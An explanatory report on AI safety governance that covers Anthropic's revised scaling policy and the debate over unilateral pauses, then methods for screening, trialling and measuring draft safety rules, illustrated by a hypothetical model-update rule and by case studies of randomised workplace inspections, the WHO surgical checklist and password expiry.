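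The original policy depended on what others would do. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) said it had expected the capability levels to create agreement about the dangers, and had hoped governments would be helping to coordinate safeguards by the time the most demanding ones were needed. Some of the plan worked. The policy pushed Anthropic to build better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

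Other parts failed. The levels were hard to measure. Anthropic's models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Governments acted more slowly than the company had hoped. The highest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, according to which security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model is "currently not possible".

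Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it says it rejected this option because it would undermine the policy's purpose. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also adds public safety goals, which the company describes as nonbinding, and Risk Reports every three to six months. California's SB 53 does not require the company to promise a pause.

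The main argument against a developer pausing alone is that it could backfire. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's claim that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". The least careful companies would then set the pace, and the paused developer would lose influence. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive made a similar point to *Time* magazine, saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

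A simple model shows what this argument requires. Suppose that each unit of a careful developer's work creates an amount of danger c, and each unit of its competitors' work creates a larger amount k. If the careful developer stops, its competitors do extra work equal to a share x of what it would have done. The pause removes c and adds xk for each unit of work, so it makes the world safer if

x < c/k.

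If the careful developer is half as dangerous as the others, its pause helps unless the others replace more than half of its work. If it is only slightly safer, they would have to replace nearly all of that work before the pause did any harm. A company that uses this argument therefore has to show both that it is much safer than its competitors and that they would quickly replace its work.

Nobody has measured x, and the model leaves out effects on both sides. A company that stops may lose the money and staff it uses for safety research, as well as its influence over new laws. But a leading company's releases also push competitors to move faster, so they might slow down if it stopped, which would make x negative. Anthropic's account of the old policy describes no pause made under it, so the company's claim is a forecast.

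Critics reply that the company abandoned a promise just as it might have begun to matter. Competition between AI companies was easy to foresee in 2023, and a promise to pause has little value if it lapses when a pause becomes expensive. The blogger Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the matter closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments. Some of them conclude that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. If that view spreads, competitors and governments will have less reason to rely on any voluntary promise, including a promise to stop if others do.

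On 18 November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* reports that the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's February decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures, which show that distrust of the company's position is widespread but are not evidence about what a pause would do.

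Less than two weeks later, Anthropic did slow down. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

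So a company can pause without having promised to, but outsiders have no written condition to check the decision against. Anthropic chose the delay's date, length and exceptions, and it could shorten the delay without breaking its old commitment, which no longer exists.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modeled a six-week training delay at one company in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In their model, the delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. This supports Anthropic's view that one company acting alone can do little to slow the field. It does not support the stronger claim that a pause makes the world less safe, since the dangerous capabilities still arrive slightly later. Any harm would have to come from a change in which company reaches them first, or from the careful company's loss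 of influence. A six-week delay is also a poor guide to an open-ended stop, which would give competitors much longer to overtake.

Amodei opposes a general pause, but one of his proposals would legally require frontier developers to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Because the requirement would apply to every developer the law covers, none of them could gain on the others by not waiting. Developers in other countries still could, unless their governments adopted the same rule.

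## Checking draft guidance before it is adopted

Screening draft guidance means checking it for ways it could cause harm before anyone adopts it. Lawmakers can still screen the waiting period that Amodei wants between frontier models, for example, because it is only a proposal. A thorough screening can have six steps, drawn from software engineering, public health and hazard analysis. Reviewers have used some of these methods on real standards or programmes, but nobody has tested all six together.

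| Step | Starts from | Produces | Can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the harm and the remedy | The draft and the incidents that prompted it | A few sentences on what the rule should prevent, and how | Effort spent on the wrong risk |
| 2. Write out the argument | Those sentences and the full text | A chain of claims, with assumptions and missing evidence marked | False assurance, unstated conditions |
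| 3. Test each clause | The clauses, one at a time | A rating for each clause, and a rewrite if needed | Checkbox compliance, useless paperwork |
| 4. Write the opposite story | Incentives, similar rules, the people who will do the work | Plausible ways for the rule to cause harm | Evasion, overreliance, displaced work |
| 5. Apply hazard prompts | The action that the rule requires | Ways in which that action could go wrong | New hazards, dangerous delays |
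| 6. Search for clashes | Existing rules about the same action | An order of priority | Rules that nobody can obey together |

A draft rule for AI developers might read, "Every change to a deployed AI model must pass the full safety evaluation before release." A deployed model is one that customers already use. The rule sounds prudent, and few people would vote against it.

### The harm and the remedy

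In this case, a change could make a model more dangerous. For example, retraining that improves a model's tax advice might also make it more willing to help with fraud. The evaluation can prevent this harm by revealing the danger, so that the developer holds the change back.

Writing this down shows that the remedy deals only with changes that add a danger, while the rule covers every change, including those that remove one.

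Standards often don't give reasons for their requirements. Graydon and Kelly (2013) point out in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards* that DO-178B, a standard for aircraft software, requires developers to ensure that changes are "recorded, approved, and implemented" but doesn't explain why. Without a reason, an engineer with an unusual product can't tell whether another method would work as well.

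### The argument from compliance to safety

People who rely on a standard argue, usually implicitly, that the product is safe enough because the developer followed the standard's requirements. Graydon and Kelly developed a way to write that argument down and check it for gaps.

The analyst starts with the conclusion that users want to draw, even if the standard never states it. Under this conclusion, the analyst lists the claims that each group of requirements is meant to establish, and under each claim, the evidence the standard requires. The analyst copies the standard's wording where possible, including anything vague, and leaves a gap wherever the text skips a step, so that flaws in the standard show up in the argument.

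Next, the analyst goes through the argument a piece at a time, using eight prompts. The analyst looks for vague wording, hidden assumptions and well-known fallacies, and judges whether each assumption is reasonable. The analyst also looks for lines of reasoning that seem independent but rest on the same evidence, normal good practice that the standard omits, and bad experience with similar systems, and lastly judges how strong the argument is overall. Finally, the analyst returns to the standard and discards any problem that came from copying the argument wrongly.

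Graydon and Kelly tried this on the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. They raised 173 issues and discarded 52. Of the 121 that remained, 60 concerned missing or inadequate evidence, 28 concerned misleading or inadequate explanations, and most of the other 33 concerned vague language. Three examples show what they found:

- At some levels of the standard, developers must show that all of a product's security interfaces "have been tested", but the standard doesn't define "tested". A companion manual accepts a list that matches each interface to a test.
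- Developers must supply source code detailed enough to build the product from. Being able to build the product from that code doesn't prove that the developer did so, and if the delivered product came from different code, reviews of the source code reveal nothing about it.
- Developers choose which assurance requirements to meet and explain their choice. The manual treats any explanation as correct unless it obviously contradicts the rest of the document. Customers may therefore believe that an evaluator has judged the requirements adequate when nobody has.

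The Common Criteria had already been through several rounds of ordinary review, so the method can find problems that such reviews miss. The analysis took one researcher several weeks. He skipped the prompt about bad experience because he was not a security specialist. Nobody ran an ordinary review for comparison, and there is no objective measure of how serious the 121 issues are. Gaps in the text also don't prove that certified products were insecure, since experienced evaluators may apply a flawed standard well.

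For the model-update rule, the argument is short:

1. Every change passed the full evaluation before release.
2. The evaluation would have revealed any serious danger that a change added.
3. Therefore no change has added a serious danger.
4. Therefore the model in use is safe enough.

The conclusion follows only if the model was safe enough to begin with. When a developer discovers a dangerous flaw in a model that customers are using, the rule delays the correction and keeps them on the dangerous version in the meantime.

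Some illustrative numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose the evaluation takes 10 days and the flaw causes 5 incidents a day. Waiting then costs

5 × 10 = 50 incidents.

Releasing the fix at once could be worse, because a hasty fix may add a new flaw. Let f be the number of incidents a day from the old flaw and w the number from the new one. Let p be the chance that the fix adds a flaw that the evaluation would have caught. If the developer releases the fix immediately and evaluates it in the meantime, it can expect 10pw incidents over the 10 days, compared with 10f if it waits. Releasing at once is better if

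p < f/w.

If the new flaw would cause 40 incidents a day, the break-even chance of a faulty fix is 5/40, or 12.5%. A developer whose urgent fixes go wrong 5% of the time can expect 20 incidents, compared with 50 from waiting. A developer whose fixes go wrong 20% of the time can expect 80, so its customers are safer under the original rule. The 15% rate of faulty corrections that Boogerd and Moonen borrowed for their study of coding rules would also favour waiting, but few faulty corrections are likely to be eight times as harmful as the original fault.

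### Compliance and benefit, clause by clause

Even a sound argument for guidance can depend on a clause that nobody knows how to follow. In *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, Fenton and Neil (1998) looked at more than 250 software standards and found no evidence that any of them improved products cost-effectively. They were more troubled that the way the standards were written would generally prevent anyone from finding out whether they did.

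They ask whether each requirement tells the developer what to do, and whether an assessor can judge objectively that the developer has done it. They then give the requirement one of four ratings. The lowest is for a requirement that mentions something without describing any property it should have. The other three depend on whether an assessor can judge compliance only subjectively, partly objectively or wholly objectively.

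One of their examples comes from IEC 1508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, which required source code to be "readable". An assessor could offer only an opinion on that. Fenton and Neil suggest four replacements:

- The developer writes a report justifying the readability of each module.
- The report also explains how the name of each variable reflects what it represents.
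- Each module has at least one commented line for every four without comments, and no more than 1,000 lines.
- An independent reviewer with stated qualifications spends at least three hours on each module, and it must score at least 3 on a scale from 0 to 4.

An assessor could check all four objectively, but they are not equally good. A developer could meet the first with a report that nobody reads, and the third with comments that explain nothing. The reviewer's score is subjective, but it comes closest to the rule's purpose. Fenton and Neil warn that objective compliance doesn't make a product fit for its purpose. If used carelessly, this step would turn a vague rule into a precise proxy and encourage checkbox compliance.

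Their second test measures benefit. They would divide a large standard into small groups of requirements, each with a single aim, and ask what each group should improve, how far people follow it and what it costs. A group passes if products get better as compliance rises, by enough to justify the cost.

A comparison of two British standards shows how far software standards were from meeting this test. The standard for pushchairs had 28 requirements, all objectively checkable and about the product itself, including 11 on properties such as safety in use. A defence standard for safety-critical software had 115 requirements, of which 88 concerned the process of making the software and none concerned how it behaves in use. Part of the difference is unavoidable, since a laboratory can tip over a pushchair but can't directly measure a very low rate of software failure. These standards are decades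 old, so the counts are weak evidence about current ones, but reviewers can classify the requirements in any draft the same way.

The model-update rule needs to define "change", "full" and "pass". Two assessors could disagree, for example, about whether a new filter counts as a change to the model. A better clause would list the tests and passing scores, and require the developer to record which version it tested and which it released. To judge the rule's benefit, reviewers could ask developers how many dangerous changes past evaluations had stopped and how many they had missed. An evaluation that has never stopped a change may be unnecessary, or too weak to detect a danger.

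### The story in which the rule does harm

Steps 1 to 3 follow the drafters' own reasoning. In step 4, reviewers assume that the rule has made things worse and work out how.

England's Young People's Development Programme shows why draft guidance should be checked early. It gave extra education, sports, arts and mentoring to teenagers whom professionals considered at risk, in order to reduce pregnancies, drug use and exclusion from school. Evaluators compared 27 sites with 27 similar places without the programme and found nearly four times as many pregnancies among girls in the programme group. The study was not randomised and many participants dropped out, but the evaluators concluded that the programme was at best ineffective and probably harmful.

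The evaluators thought of a possible explanation only afterwards, so they had no figures to test it. The government had set recruitment targets, and some providers met them by taking pupils sent by their schools during lesson time. Missing normal lessons may have made these pupils feel labelled as deviant.

Some health researchers describe in advance how a programme could cause harm, using what they call a "dark logic model". *Communities in charge of alcohol (CICA)*, the plan for a trial of a programme involving alcohol health champions, includes one. The researchers listed possible harms by category and considered each using one of three approaches that Bonell and colleagues recommend: asking how people and institutions might interact in unintended ways, comparing similar programmes, and consulting people who know the local conditions. *Hospital at home (virtual wards)* describes a similar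 model for hospital care in patients' homes, which its developers used to find gaps in the evidence. Stratil, Biallas and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipating & assessing adverse consequences of public health interventions*, offer a broader framework for the same task because they think researchers have largely overlooked it.

Health researchers have therefore used this step on real programmes, but these examples don't establish that it prevented any harm. Applying it to an AI rule is a further step. For the model-update rule, the story might go like this:

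Suppose a developer learns that its model gives dangerous advice about drug doses, and an engineer has a fix the same day. The rule requires a ten-day evaluation before each release, so the company releases its changes together once a month, and the fix has to wait for 30 others. The combined version fails the evaluation, and nobody can tell which change caused the failure. A manager then notices that the rule covers only changes to the "model", so the team adds a line about doses to the standing instructions that accompany each customer's request, and releases it without any test.

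The company in this example follows the rule. It combines changes because each evaluation is expensive, and it uses untested instructions because the rule doesn't cover them. Reviewers can't tell from reading the draft how likely either response is, but the engineers who handle urgent faults could probably say whether they would do the same.

### Hazard prompts for a written rule

Engineers use prompts to find hazards rather than relying on imagination alone, and reviewers can borrow these prompts. One source of them is STPA, the method that Jatho's group used on a drug prescription monitor. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains that STPA treats accidents as problems of control. Analysts describe a system as a hierarchy of controllers, each of which limits what happens below it. They then ask what would happen if a controller failed to act, stopped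 too soon or carried on too long.

A safety rule fits this description because it controls what a developer may release. HAZOP supplies further prompts, which engineers form by combining a word with a property such as flow or time. A University of Idaho guide lists words such as "more", "less", "none", "reverse", "part of" and "other than". In a chemical plant, "reverse" and "flow" suggest liquid running backwards through a pipe. The table applies some of these prompts to the evaluation that the draft rule requires.

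| Prompt | What could happen | Possible change to the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Not done | The team calls a change "configuration" and skips the evaluation | Define a change to include filters and standing instructions |
| Done late | The evaluation team is busy, so an urgent fix waits three weeks | Put urgent fixes first and set a time limit |
| Done too much | A spelling correction takes up 10 days of testing | Allow a shorter test for minor changes |
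| Done in part | The team tests the model without the tools that customers connect to it | Test the system as customers use it |
| Done in another way | The team tests one version and releases another | Record an identifier for both versions |
| Reverse | A new version proves dangerous, but going back to the old one is also a "change" | Allow a return to an earlier version |

The "reverse" row shows why a fixed list of prompts is useful. Read literally, the draft forbids a developer from withdrawing a dangerous update until it has evaluated the withdrawal for 10 days. No drafter would intend this, and most developers would ignore it, but a cautious company lawyer might follow it.

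*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes using the results of such an analysis to check safety cases and decide where developers need capability thresholds. Both STPA papers are about AI systems and their developers, so applying the prompts to the wording of a rule is still a proposal.

### Clashes with existing rules

A rule may pass every earlier step and still conflict with another rule. In the United States, two sensible requirements for government computer systems conflicted much as the model-update rule conflicts with an urgent fix.

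Federal agencies must protect data with encryption components that an official programme has tested and validated. They must also repair known security flaws, but a repair changes the component, and the new version may not yet be validated. An agency then has to choose between a validated component with a known flaw and a repaired one without validation. In *Strengthening the Use of Cryptography to Secure Federal Cloud Systems* (2024), FedRAMP, the federal programme that reviews the security of cloud services, explained the danger of delaying repairs. It quoted a government estimate that, of the flaws attackers are known to exploit, they use 42% on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days.

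FedRAMP published a draft policy with a list of questions and took comments for a month. In the final version, FedRAMP (2025) generally prefers the repaired component, even if it has not been validated. Cloud companies must record which components they use and submit major new versions for validation within six months of release. There are exceptions, such as when a company has already blocked the flaw by other means.

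FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) now counts updates to validated components as well as the validated components themselves, even for the class of services with the strictest requirement. A note added in October 2026 excludes any new algorithm that an update introduces, because nobody has validated it. Without the note, a company could have used the allowance for repairs to introduce an untested algorithm.

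The priority given to repairs is based on a judgement about risk, not on a count of attacks prevented, but it gives cloud companies a clear answer before an emergency.

To find such clashes, reviewers list the existing rules on the same action and look for a situation in which nobody could obey both the old rule and the new one. Checking one new rule against the 258 recommendations that Crichton and colleagues used takes only 258 comparisons, while comparing every pair among them would take 33,153. For the model-update rule, an obvious existing rule to check is a company policy that requires staff to correct dangerous faults within, say, 48 hours.

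### A second draft

The first draft needs a way for developers to release urgent fixes that doesn't let them avoid the evaluation whenever they are in a hurry. An EU certification scheme for computer security, based on the Common Criteria, offers a model (EUR-Lex, 2025). Under this scheme, a minor change to a certified product needs only a report, while a major change needs a new evaluation, which can reuse earlier results that still apply. If a repair addresses a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects, the company may release it during the re-evaluation but must submit it to the testing laboratory within five working days. The company can do this only if the laboratory has checked its repair procedure in advance.

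A second draft of the model-update rule could use the same idea:

> 1. A developer may release a new version of a deployed AI model, including its filters and standing instructions, only after that version passes the tests in Annex A.
> 2. A developer may return to an earlier version that passed, or switch off a feature, at any time.
> 3. If the version in use is causing a harm listed in Annex B, the developer may release a correction that changes nothing else and has passed the one-day tests in Annex C.
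> 4. A developer may use paragraph 3 only if a recent drill has shown that it can restore the previous version within an hour. After the release it must monitor incidents, and restore the previous version if they rise.
> 5. The developer must start the Annex A tests as soon as the correction is ready and finish them within 10 days.

Take the developer whose fixes go wrong 20% of the time, and suppose that the one-day tests catch half of the bad fixes. Every fix costs 5 incidents during the day of testing. In 10% of cases the tests catch a bad fix, and the old flaw causes 45 more incidents over the remaining nine days. In another 10% a bad fix gets through, causes 40 incidents in a day and is withdrawn, after which the old flaw causes 40 more in eight days. The expected total is

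5 + 0.1 × 45 + 0.1 × 80 = 17.5 incidents.

| Rule | Expected incidents in 10 days |
|---|---|
| Full evaluation before release | 50 |
| Immediate release, evaluation in the meantime | 80 |
| Second draft, if monitoring reveals a bad fix within a day | 17.5 |
| Second draft, if nobody notices a bad fix until the evaluation ends | 45.5 |

The second draft is much better than the first if the developer notices a bad fix quickly. If the developer doesn't, most of the advantage disappears, and a new flaw that caused more than 45 incidents a day would make the second draft worse.

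Redrafting guidance can introduce new faults, just as correcting software can. In *Can software engineering methods give us better software safety standards?*, Inge (2023) suggests thinking of standards as software "executed by an organisation rather than a computer". Inge tried review techniques from software engineering on Def Stan 00-055, a British defence standard for the safety of programmable systems, and reports that they can help. Reviewers can keep a list of awkward cases, such as an urgent fix, a return to an old version and a spelling correction. They can work through the whole list whenever the text changes, as programmers rerun their old tests after each correction.

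Screening the second draft turns up several new problems:

- The argument now depends on monitoring. A sudden rise in complaints is easy to see, but nobody may notice for months that a model has started to help people make weapons. The emergency route should exclude corrections that could affect such dangers.
- An assessor can't easily verify that a correction "must change nothing else". Retraining a model to improve one answer may alter many others. The draft could allow only filters and disabled features in an emergency, or require the developer to compare the model's answers to a fixed set of ordinary requests.
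- In the harmful story, a developer that is behind a competitor describes a product launch as a correction. Publishing the number of emergency releases would make this easier to spot.
- If the developer misses the 10-day deadline, withdrawing the correction would bring back the old flaw. Barring the developer from other releases until it finishes the tests would be safer.
- An earlier version may contain a security hole that attackers now know about, so a developer should not return to it without checking its known flaws.

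A third draft could address these points, but each addition makes the rule longer and creates more ways for it to go wrong. Reviewers should stop revising when the remaining problems would do less harm than delaying the rule further.

### What reviewers cannot find at a desk

Whether the first draft of the model-update rule protects people depends on how often urgent fixes go wrong. Reviewers can calculate that the answer changes at a failure rate of 12.5%, but they can't tell from the rule whether a particular developer's rate is above or below that. Developers that keep records of past fixes could estimate their own rate. How quickly they notice a bad fix matters just as much, and reviewers would learn more about that from a drill than from any document.

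Reviewers also can't establish what people will do. They can predict that staff will save up changes or that customers will trust an evaluated model too much, but only observation will show how many do. A developer drafting a model specification can learn a little more by giving models difficult requests, as Zhang and colleagues did in their stress test.

Reviewers miss other dangers because they share the drafters' blind spots. Graydon and Kelly accept that an analyst who doesn't know about a useful practice may not notice that it is missing. Knight (2012), in *A Standard for Standards?*, complains that people often write the standards that will apply to them, and considers public comment an ineffective check. Knight proposes a committee of independent experts, paid by the standards body and involved from the start, with language specialists to look for unclear text. The standard would name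 the committee's members to give them a reason to be thorough. However, an independent committee might know less about daily work than the people it replaces.

Even an excellent review can't show that a standard will reduce accidents. McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, suggests an easier question for standards with several levels of strictness: does each higher level remove more uncertainty about the software than the one below? Experts could first assess this on paper, and McDermid suspects that some existing standards would fail. Their assessment would also indicate whether harder tests were worthwhile, first in experiments, perhaps with students, and then with data from companies.

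## Trying guidance out, measuring its effect and withdrawing it

A trial can show how people respond to a draft rule, which reviewers can only guess from reading it. Some organisations follow the draft while similar ones carry on without it, and researchers compare the results. A trial of the model-update rule would show how quickly developers notice a bad fix and whether they start describing product launches as urgent corrections.

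Most safety guidance is never tested this way. Governments and companies usually adopt it everywhere at once, which leaves no group without it for comparison. This is the unplanned experiment that Graydon and Holloway described.

### Designing a trial

A trial needs a fair comparison group. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, 2012), testimony to a US congressional committee, explains how comparisons go wrong without one. Inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident. These workplaces have more injuries than others, which can make inspections look harmful. But injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad spell, whether or not an inspector comes, which can make a useless inspection look effective.

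Voluntary schemes have a similar problem. To join one American programme for safe workplaces, a company must have an injury rate below its industry's average. Levine imagines 100 average companies that adopt the programme's methods, and assumes the methods do nothing. Two years later, some have fewer injuries by luck, and only those may join. The members' injury rates have fallen below average, so the programme appears to work. An AI safety certificate that required a clean incident record would look effective for the same reason.

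Drawing lots avoids both problems, because in a large enough trial the groups will be alike on average except for the rule. If everyone in a hospital or company has to follow the rule together, researchers can draw lots among organisations instead of individuals. A "stepped-wedge" trial suits a government that has already decided to act, because every organisation eventually adopts the rule. The organisations adopt it in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison.

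Researchers also need to measure the outcome separately from compliance. American inspectors often find incomplete injury records and order companies to improve them, so recorded injuries can rise while real ones fall. Reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled in the late 1980s, after the regulator fined a few of them for poor records. A rule that makes AI developers report incidents could have the same effect. Researchers testing such a rule should measure harm another way, for example from insurance claims.

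Before the trial starts, its sponsor should publish which outcome matters most and what result would stop adoption. For the model-update rule, the sponsor might agree to stop if developers using the emergency route had 20% more incidents than the others. Without such a commitment, people who have spent years on a rule can explain away almost any result or search for a flattering one. If a trial of a useless rule measures 20 independent outcomes, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

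A common approximation for the number of cases needed in each group is

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²,

where p is the average rate of the outcome and d is the difference the trial should be able to detect. A trial of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of d. If 10% of urgent fixes go wrong and a rule might halve that, p is 0.075, d is 0.05, and each group needs about 444 fixes.

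Few companies build frontier models, so researchers might have to choose at random among individual fixes rather than among developers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes other difficulties in trials of how using AI affects people, some of which also apply to trials of guidance. People in the comparison group may use AI anyway, just as a company might copy a rule that its competitors are testing. A developer may also update a model during a trial, so researchers should record which version each group has.

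Finding participants can be hard too. In *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence*, Holloway and Johnson (2014) proposed experiments to test whether regulators can judge safety arguments as well as they judge compliance with detailed rules. They thought it very unlikely that enough regulators would take part. A government can avoid this problem by making the lottery part of the programme.

### Catastrophes too rare to count

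If an event has not happened in n years of use, researchers can be 95% confident only that its yearly rate is below about 3/n. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case set a limit of one catastrophe in ten million years. To show by counting catastrophes that a system meets that limit, someone would have to run it, or identical copies, for a total of about 30 million years without one.

Aviation has the same problem, and Rushby and two colleagues suggest how certifiers get around it. Let f be the probability that an aircraft's software has no dangerous faults at all, and q the chance that faulty software fails on any one flight. The probability of n flights without a failure is then

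f + (1 − f)(1 − q)ⁿ.

This probability never falls below f, however large n becomes, so careful engineering supports a prediction that no test could. Flying without failure strengthens that prediction. If f is above 0.9, a worst-case calculation puts the probability well above f once the aircraft has completed more than a tenth of the n flights without failure. By that rule, 1,000 failure-free test flights would support a total of about 10,000, and those, if also failure-free, would support about 100,000. Regulators can therefore let a small fleet fly first and gain confidence as it grows.

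An AI developer could release a product in the same gradual way, but with less confidence. The method assumes that the software stays the same, and nobody has a sound way to estimate f for a large AI model.

Trials can also measure events that would come before a catastrophe. Researchers might count the dangerous updates that an evaluation missed, plant known faults to see who catches them, or time how long staff take to shut down a system in a drill. These measures are useful only if the events they track share causes with the catastrophe. In construction, minor injuries proved a poor guide to deaths, and counting rude answers would reveal little about whether a model helps people build weapons. A better measure would be how much useful help testers get when they pose as criminals.

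### Workplace inspections chosen by lot

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some companies in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these companies with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen. To avoid the problem with injury records, the study used workers' compensation claims, because inspections give companies no reason to report those claims differently.

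Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected companies relative to the others (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%). The cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no unintended harm to jobs, wages, sales or credit ratings. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected companies had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Levine calls this a randomised controlled trial, but a review by the US Department of Labor rates the evidence as moderate. The researchers had no list of the companies that had been in the lottery and lost, so they had to pick similar companies afterwards for comparison.

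The same team later studied a federal programme with a proper list of 13,251 workplaces. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work, reports that workplaces chosen by the lottery had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years, though the result fell just short of statistical significance. Inspections themselves probably had a larger effect, since about 20% of the chosen workplaces were never inspected and 24% of the others were inspected later. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, or 9%. They calculate that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many by choosing workplaces where inspections would help most.

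These studies are good evidence that safety enforcement can work. They test the rules less directly, but Levine points out that if the rules had been costly and useless, inspections would have raised costs without reducing injuries. The inspectors gave up little for the studies, because the agency could not have visited every workplace anyway. An AI regulator with too few staff to examine every company could also choose companies at random and learn whether its examinations help.

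### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) published a 19-item checklist for surgical teams in 2008. The team pauses before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Its members confirm the patient's identity and the operation, introduce themselves by name, discuss what might go wrong and count the sponges.

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals around the world, comparing 3,733 patients before its introduction with 3,955 after. Complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%. Thousands of hospitals adopted the checklist or expressed interest in it.

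From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared three-month periods before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, covering more than 215,000 operations. The complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82% and the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65%, but neither change was statistically significant.

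One explanation is that surgical teams didn't really use the checklist. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations, but nobody watched the operations to check. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes the patient safety expert Lucian Leape, who wrote that "gaming is universal" and that staff will tick every box if they have to. In *When checklists work and when they don’t*, the surgeon Atul Gawande says that British hospitals also reported almost universal use, while observers saw teams follow the critical elements in 9% of cases. Gawande helped to develop the checklist, so he has a stake in this explanation, but it fits what happens elsewhere when compliance is judged by paperwork.

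Gawande also objects that the study was too small and measured results too soon. Urbach and colleagues reply that a study of this size can't have missed the large benefits reported earlier. Both have a point. With about 107,000 operations in each group, the formula for trial size gives a smallest detectable difference of about 0.10 percentage points. The study would very probably have detected the change if deaths had halved, but it could easily have missed a real fall of 0.06 points. If that fall was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months.

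The early results may also have overstated the checklist's effect. Haynes and colleagues had no comparison group, and staff may have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were watching. Replying to critics in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) argue that perfect care could prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths, so a checklist could hardly halve them. Many of the checklist's items had also been standard practice in North America for years, which left less to improve. Even in the 2009 study, the fall in the death rate at hospitals in rich countries, from 0.9% to 0.6%, was not statistically significant.

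South Carolina instead invited hospitals to join a voluntary programme with twelve steps for introducing the checklist, according to Harvard's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths*. Mathias (2017) gives the death rates for the hospitals that completed the programme and for the rest of the state. The rates in the table can be compared only within a row, because the hospitals performed different mixes of operations.

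| Hospitals | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|
| Eight in the WHO study | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 101 in Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| 14 in South Carolina that completed the programme | 3.38% | 2.84% |
| 44 others in South Carolina | 3.50% | 3.71% |

This supports the view that training and commitment matter, but hospitals that volunteer for a long programme and finish it may have been improving anyway. A trial in two Norwegian hospitals introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties in random order, and complications fell. But *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, notes that the trial's researchers left out the 25.6% of operations in which staff had not followed the checklist. Staff are most likely to skip it in emergencies, when patients are already in more danger, so leaving those cases out makes the checklist look more effective than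 it is.

The checklist probably helps where teams use it properly, and there is little sign that Ontario's rule backfired overall. Complications did rise after same-day surgery, but this was one of many comparisons, and the study doesn't explain how a checklist could have caused the rise. Ontario could have learned much more by introducing the checklist to hospitals in random order and sending observers to a sample of operations. If deaths had not fallen, the observers could have shown whether the checklist didn't work even when used well, or whether teams were using it badly and the province should spend money on training.

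### Regular password changes

For years, many organisations made people choose a new password every few months, so that a thief who had stolen a password could use it only until the next change. The rule works only if the thief can't guess the new password from the old one.

Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter tested that assumption in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010). They studied old accounts at the University of North Carolina, which had required users to change their passwords every three months. They worked out some of each user's earlier passwords, then tried to predict later ones using common alterations, such as adding one to a number. For 17% of the accounts, they could guess the next password in fewer than five attempts, few enough to try on an ordinary login page. An attacker with a stolen file of scrambled passwords could find the next password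 for 41% of accounts within seconds.

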